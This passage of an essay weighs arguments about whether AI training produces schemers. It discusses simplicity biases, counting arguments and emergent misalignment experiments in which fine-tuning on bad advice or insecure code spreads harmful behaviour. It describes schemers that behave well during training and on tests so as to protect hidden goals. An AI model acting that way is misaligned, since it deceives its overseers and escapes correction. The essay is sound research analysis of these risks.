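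He also doubts the argument's predictions about the goals themselves. If training always found the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise the amount of hydrogen, even though hydrogen played no part in its training. That seems unlikely, especially if reward training tends to keep a model close to its starting state, as Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor*. We could suppose instead that goals become simpler for a model when they are relevant to its training. But this would also make the intended goal simpler, because it is extremely relevant to the training.

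A very strong preference for simple goals in training could even remove a model's reason to scheme. In the usual account, a model schemes by behaving well during training so that training won't change its goal. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones however well the model behaves, good behavior won't protect its current goal.

### Long values and small genomes

Many people who worry about scheming believe that human values have no short description, while the general ability to pursue goals does. If so, a search for short, capable agents would find many that don't share our values before it found one that does. This is plausible for a search that starts from nothing, because people care about many things, make exceptions, and disagree with one another.

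But a language model that has learned from human text already represents much of what people value, so only the extra bits needed to turn that knowledge into a goal matter. Carlsmith's estimate suggests that this could be very few. Hubinger's concern about pointers remains, because the model will also have concepts of what people say they want and what they reward. Choosing among these concepts may take only a few bits, but training can select the right one only if it includes situations where they differ.

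The other half of the belief, that the ability to pursue goals is short to describe, comes partly from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper Hubinger co-wrote. A model can store a goal and a procedure that searches for ways to achieve it, instead of storing the right response to every situation. The paper argued that training will tend to favour such models because they are a compressed form of a complicated policy.

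*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects that this argument leaves out how much computation a program takes to run. A compact program that searches can take far too long, as the shortest program for solving sudoku does. Gradient descent favors the best use of a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 steps in a row with many operations in each. A model that uses those steps to compare possible plans can't also use them to apply rules that go straight to a good answer.

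Human evolution is the usual example of a search process that produced agents with goals of their own, but the essay argues that it is weak evidence about what gradient descent will produce. A genome is far too small to list all the connections in a brain, so it has to encode compact rules for growing one and letting it learn. A modern neural network has more parameters than it needs and can store a huge number of separate habits. Future training methods might reduce this difference by limiting how much information a model can store. The essay also acknowledges that networks may learn to search in tasks such as random mazes, which offer few shortcuts.

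A commenter on the essay answered that training can favour simple behaviour without any such bottleneck, because more parameter settings produce simple behaviour than complex behaviour. Valle Pérez and colleagues found this in small networks. The author replied with the example of a network consisting of a single table of numbers. Every table computes a different function, so in general no function has a shorter description than its table.

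Real networks have much more redundancy than that, so the commenter is probably right that they favour some kind of simplicity. But the measurements on small networks concern functions of a few bits, so they don't show whether "search for plans that achieve this goal" is simple for a large network. If a model consists mostly of habits, it has no separate goal whose length we could compare with another goal's.

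### Counting goals and counting functions

Carlsmith gave more weight to the argument that far more goals would lead a model to scheme than to behave well without scheming. In the strict version of this argument, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith relied on a looser version, in which there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we know why training would avoid it.

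*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn, since almost all functions that fit the training data are wrong on other inputs. Yet networks trained on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

Networks can also represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else. These networks scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad solutions were close to the good one in parameter space, but ordinary training did not find them.

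Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we know of no reason to favour one. The result depends on what we treat as a possibility. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then a random straight line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle. Similarly, the probability that a random goal is of a particular kind depends on how we choose the goal at random.

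Hubinger answered that Belrose and Pope had made a basic mathematical mistake about simplicity and counting. Steven Byrnes explained the point in the discussion of their essay. If we count programs instead of functions, simple functions are more common, just as simple phenotypes have more genotypes. Counting programs and favouring simplicity then give the same answer, and neither predicts that networks will fail to learn. A program that memorises 992 sums and does something arbitrary elsewhere has to specify far more bits than one that adds.

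Suppose, as a small example, that every program has 100 bits, of which the planning machinery takes 30 and the goal takes 20. The other 50 bits do nothing. Only one setting of the 20 goal bits means "be helpful", so there are 2^50 helpful programs. If every other setting leads to scheming, there are about 2^70 schemers, a million times as many. But if scheming needs 25 more bits of machinery, there are only about 2^45 schemers, and helpful programs outnumber them by 32 to one.

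Byrnes would reject the second calculation for powerful AI, because if we assume that a model can already plan far ahead and deceive people, we have assumed that it has the machinery for both, whatever its goal. This seems right about general abilities, but a model that can deceive may still need something more to do so consistently throughout training. The result depends on how many bits that takes, as it did in Carlsmith's estimate.

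Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a separate place for its goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that another network rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick one that happens to fool the rating network, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It wouldn't hack a computer or blackmail anyone to prevent lawsuits. The system contains an objective, but we couldn't predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues that objective by every possible means. (The hospital still wouldn't get its operations, so the example is more reassuring about scheming than about safety in general.)

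In a later comment, Belrose wrote that it would be a shock if the simplicity bias of neural networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. If Belrose is right, counting programs may be no better a guide to what networks learn than counting functions. We would have to count parameter settings, weighted by how likely training is to reach them, and nobody knows how to do this for a goal in a large model.

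Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that it could misbehave without being caught. They put the probability that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. That estimate is hard to justify from the failure of the counting argument, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare. Networks generalise well from 992 sums, which shows that training is strongly biased towards some solutions, but not that it is biased towards honest goals.

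Another participant in the discussion pointed to a video-game agent. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although countless other rules would also have fitted those episodes. Byrnes answers that such agents were far too simple to scheme. A capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, so we can't use success in this test to estimate how often training produces schemers.

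*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes the middle position that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how training works. When a commenter argued that friendly goals are rare under almost any way of counting, the author replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. But evolution produces legs easily because they are useful to the animals it selects. We would need to know whether training selects for friendly goals in a similar way.

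### Training on one kind of bad behaviour

Experiments can show which of two solutions training is more likely to produce when both fit the data. Betley and colleagues found an example by accident when they trained language models to write insecure code and the models also became harmful in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with other training data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

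A model that learns to give bad medical advice could learn a narrow rule, "give bad advice about medicine", or a general one, "give bad advice". The general rule is shorter in English. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) as arguing that general misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. We would expect this if training favours simple solutions and "give bad advice" is simple for the model as well as for us.

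Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues (2025) suggested that misalignment is a simple change to a model. They compared misaligned models' activations, which are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, and looked for the direction in which activations for misaligned answers differ from those for other answers. Models trained on different data had similar directions, with a cosine similarity mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. A change along a single harmful direction would have a very short description.

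Li and colleagues tested how broadly the general solution applies. They trained models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, in 12 combinations of model and training data. They gave each trained model 822 prompts that it could answer in a harmful way, and another language model scored how harmful the answers were. Before training, they had measured how far each prompt was from the average training example in the model's activations.

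Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer of each network that gave the best result. Both choices tend to strengthen the correlation, but many other layers showed the same pattern. The scores were only moderately reliable, with a 0.6 correlation to human judgements.

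The form of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. If the models had simply learned to be harmful, the format should have made less difference.

They also found no single direction that all misaligned models share. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of about zero. Removing the medical-advice direction from a model trained on medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

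Bad behaviour spread well beyond the training topic, which is consistent with the claim that a narrow solution is harder to learn. But it spread to prompts that the original model already represented similarly to the training prompts. The models learned something closer to "behave this way in situations like these" than to "be harmful", and the original model determined which situations were alike. Someone who knew only that "be harmful" is a short instruction in English would have predicted too much harm on distant prompts and too little effect from the format.

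*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that a comparison of how stable two solutions are may partly reflect accidental features of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, which could make the good solution look much more stable than the bad one, but the difference came largely from the lengths of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened these out, they could repeatedly switch models between aligned and misaligned behavior. They also found little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

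Emergent misalignment also differs from scheming. After learning from examples of bad behaviour, the models behave badly in the open when researchers test them, whereas a schemer behaves well in training and on tests because it expects this to serve a later goal. The models in these experiments don't need to have a long-term goal or know that they are in training. Li and colleagues also used only supervised training on fixed examples, while worries about scheming usually involve training by reward.

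The difficulty of learning a narrow solution leads to opposite predictions about scheming, depending on how we describe a schemer. A model with a narrow solution behaves badly on one topic and well on others. A schemer also behaves differently in different situations, so if training makes such divisions hard to learn, scheming should be harder to learn. But we could equally describe the schemer as following a single rule everywhere, "do whatever gets the most coins in the end", which involves no such division. We can't tell from the experiments which description is closer to how a network would encode a schemer.
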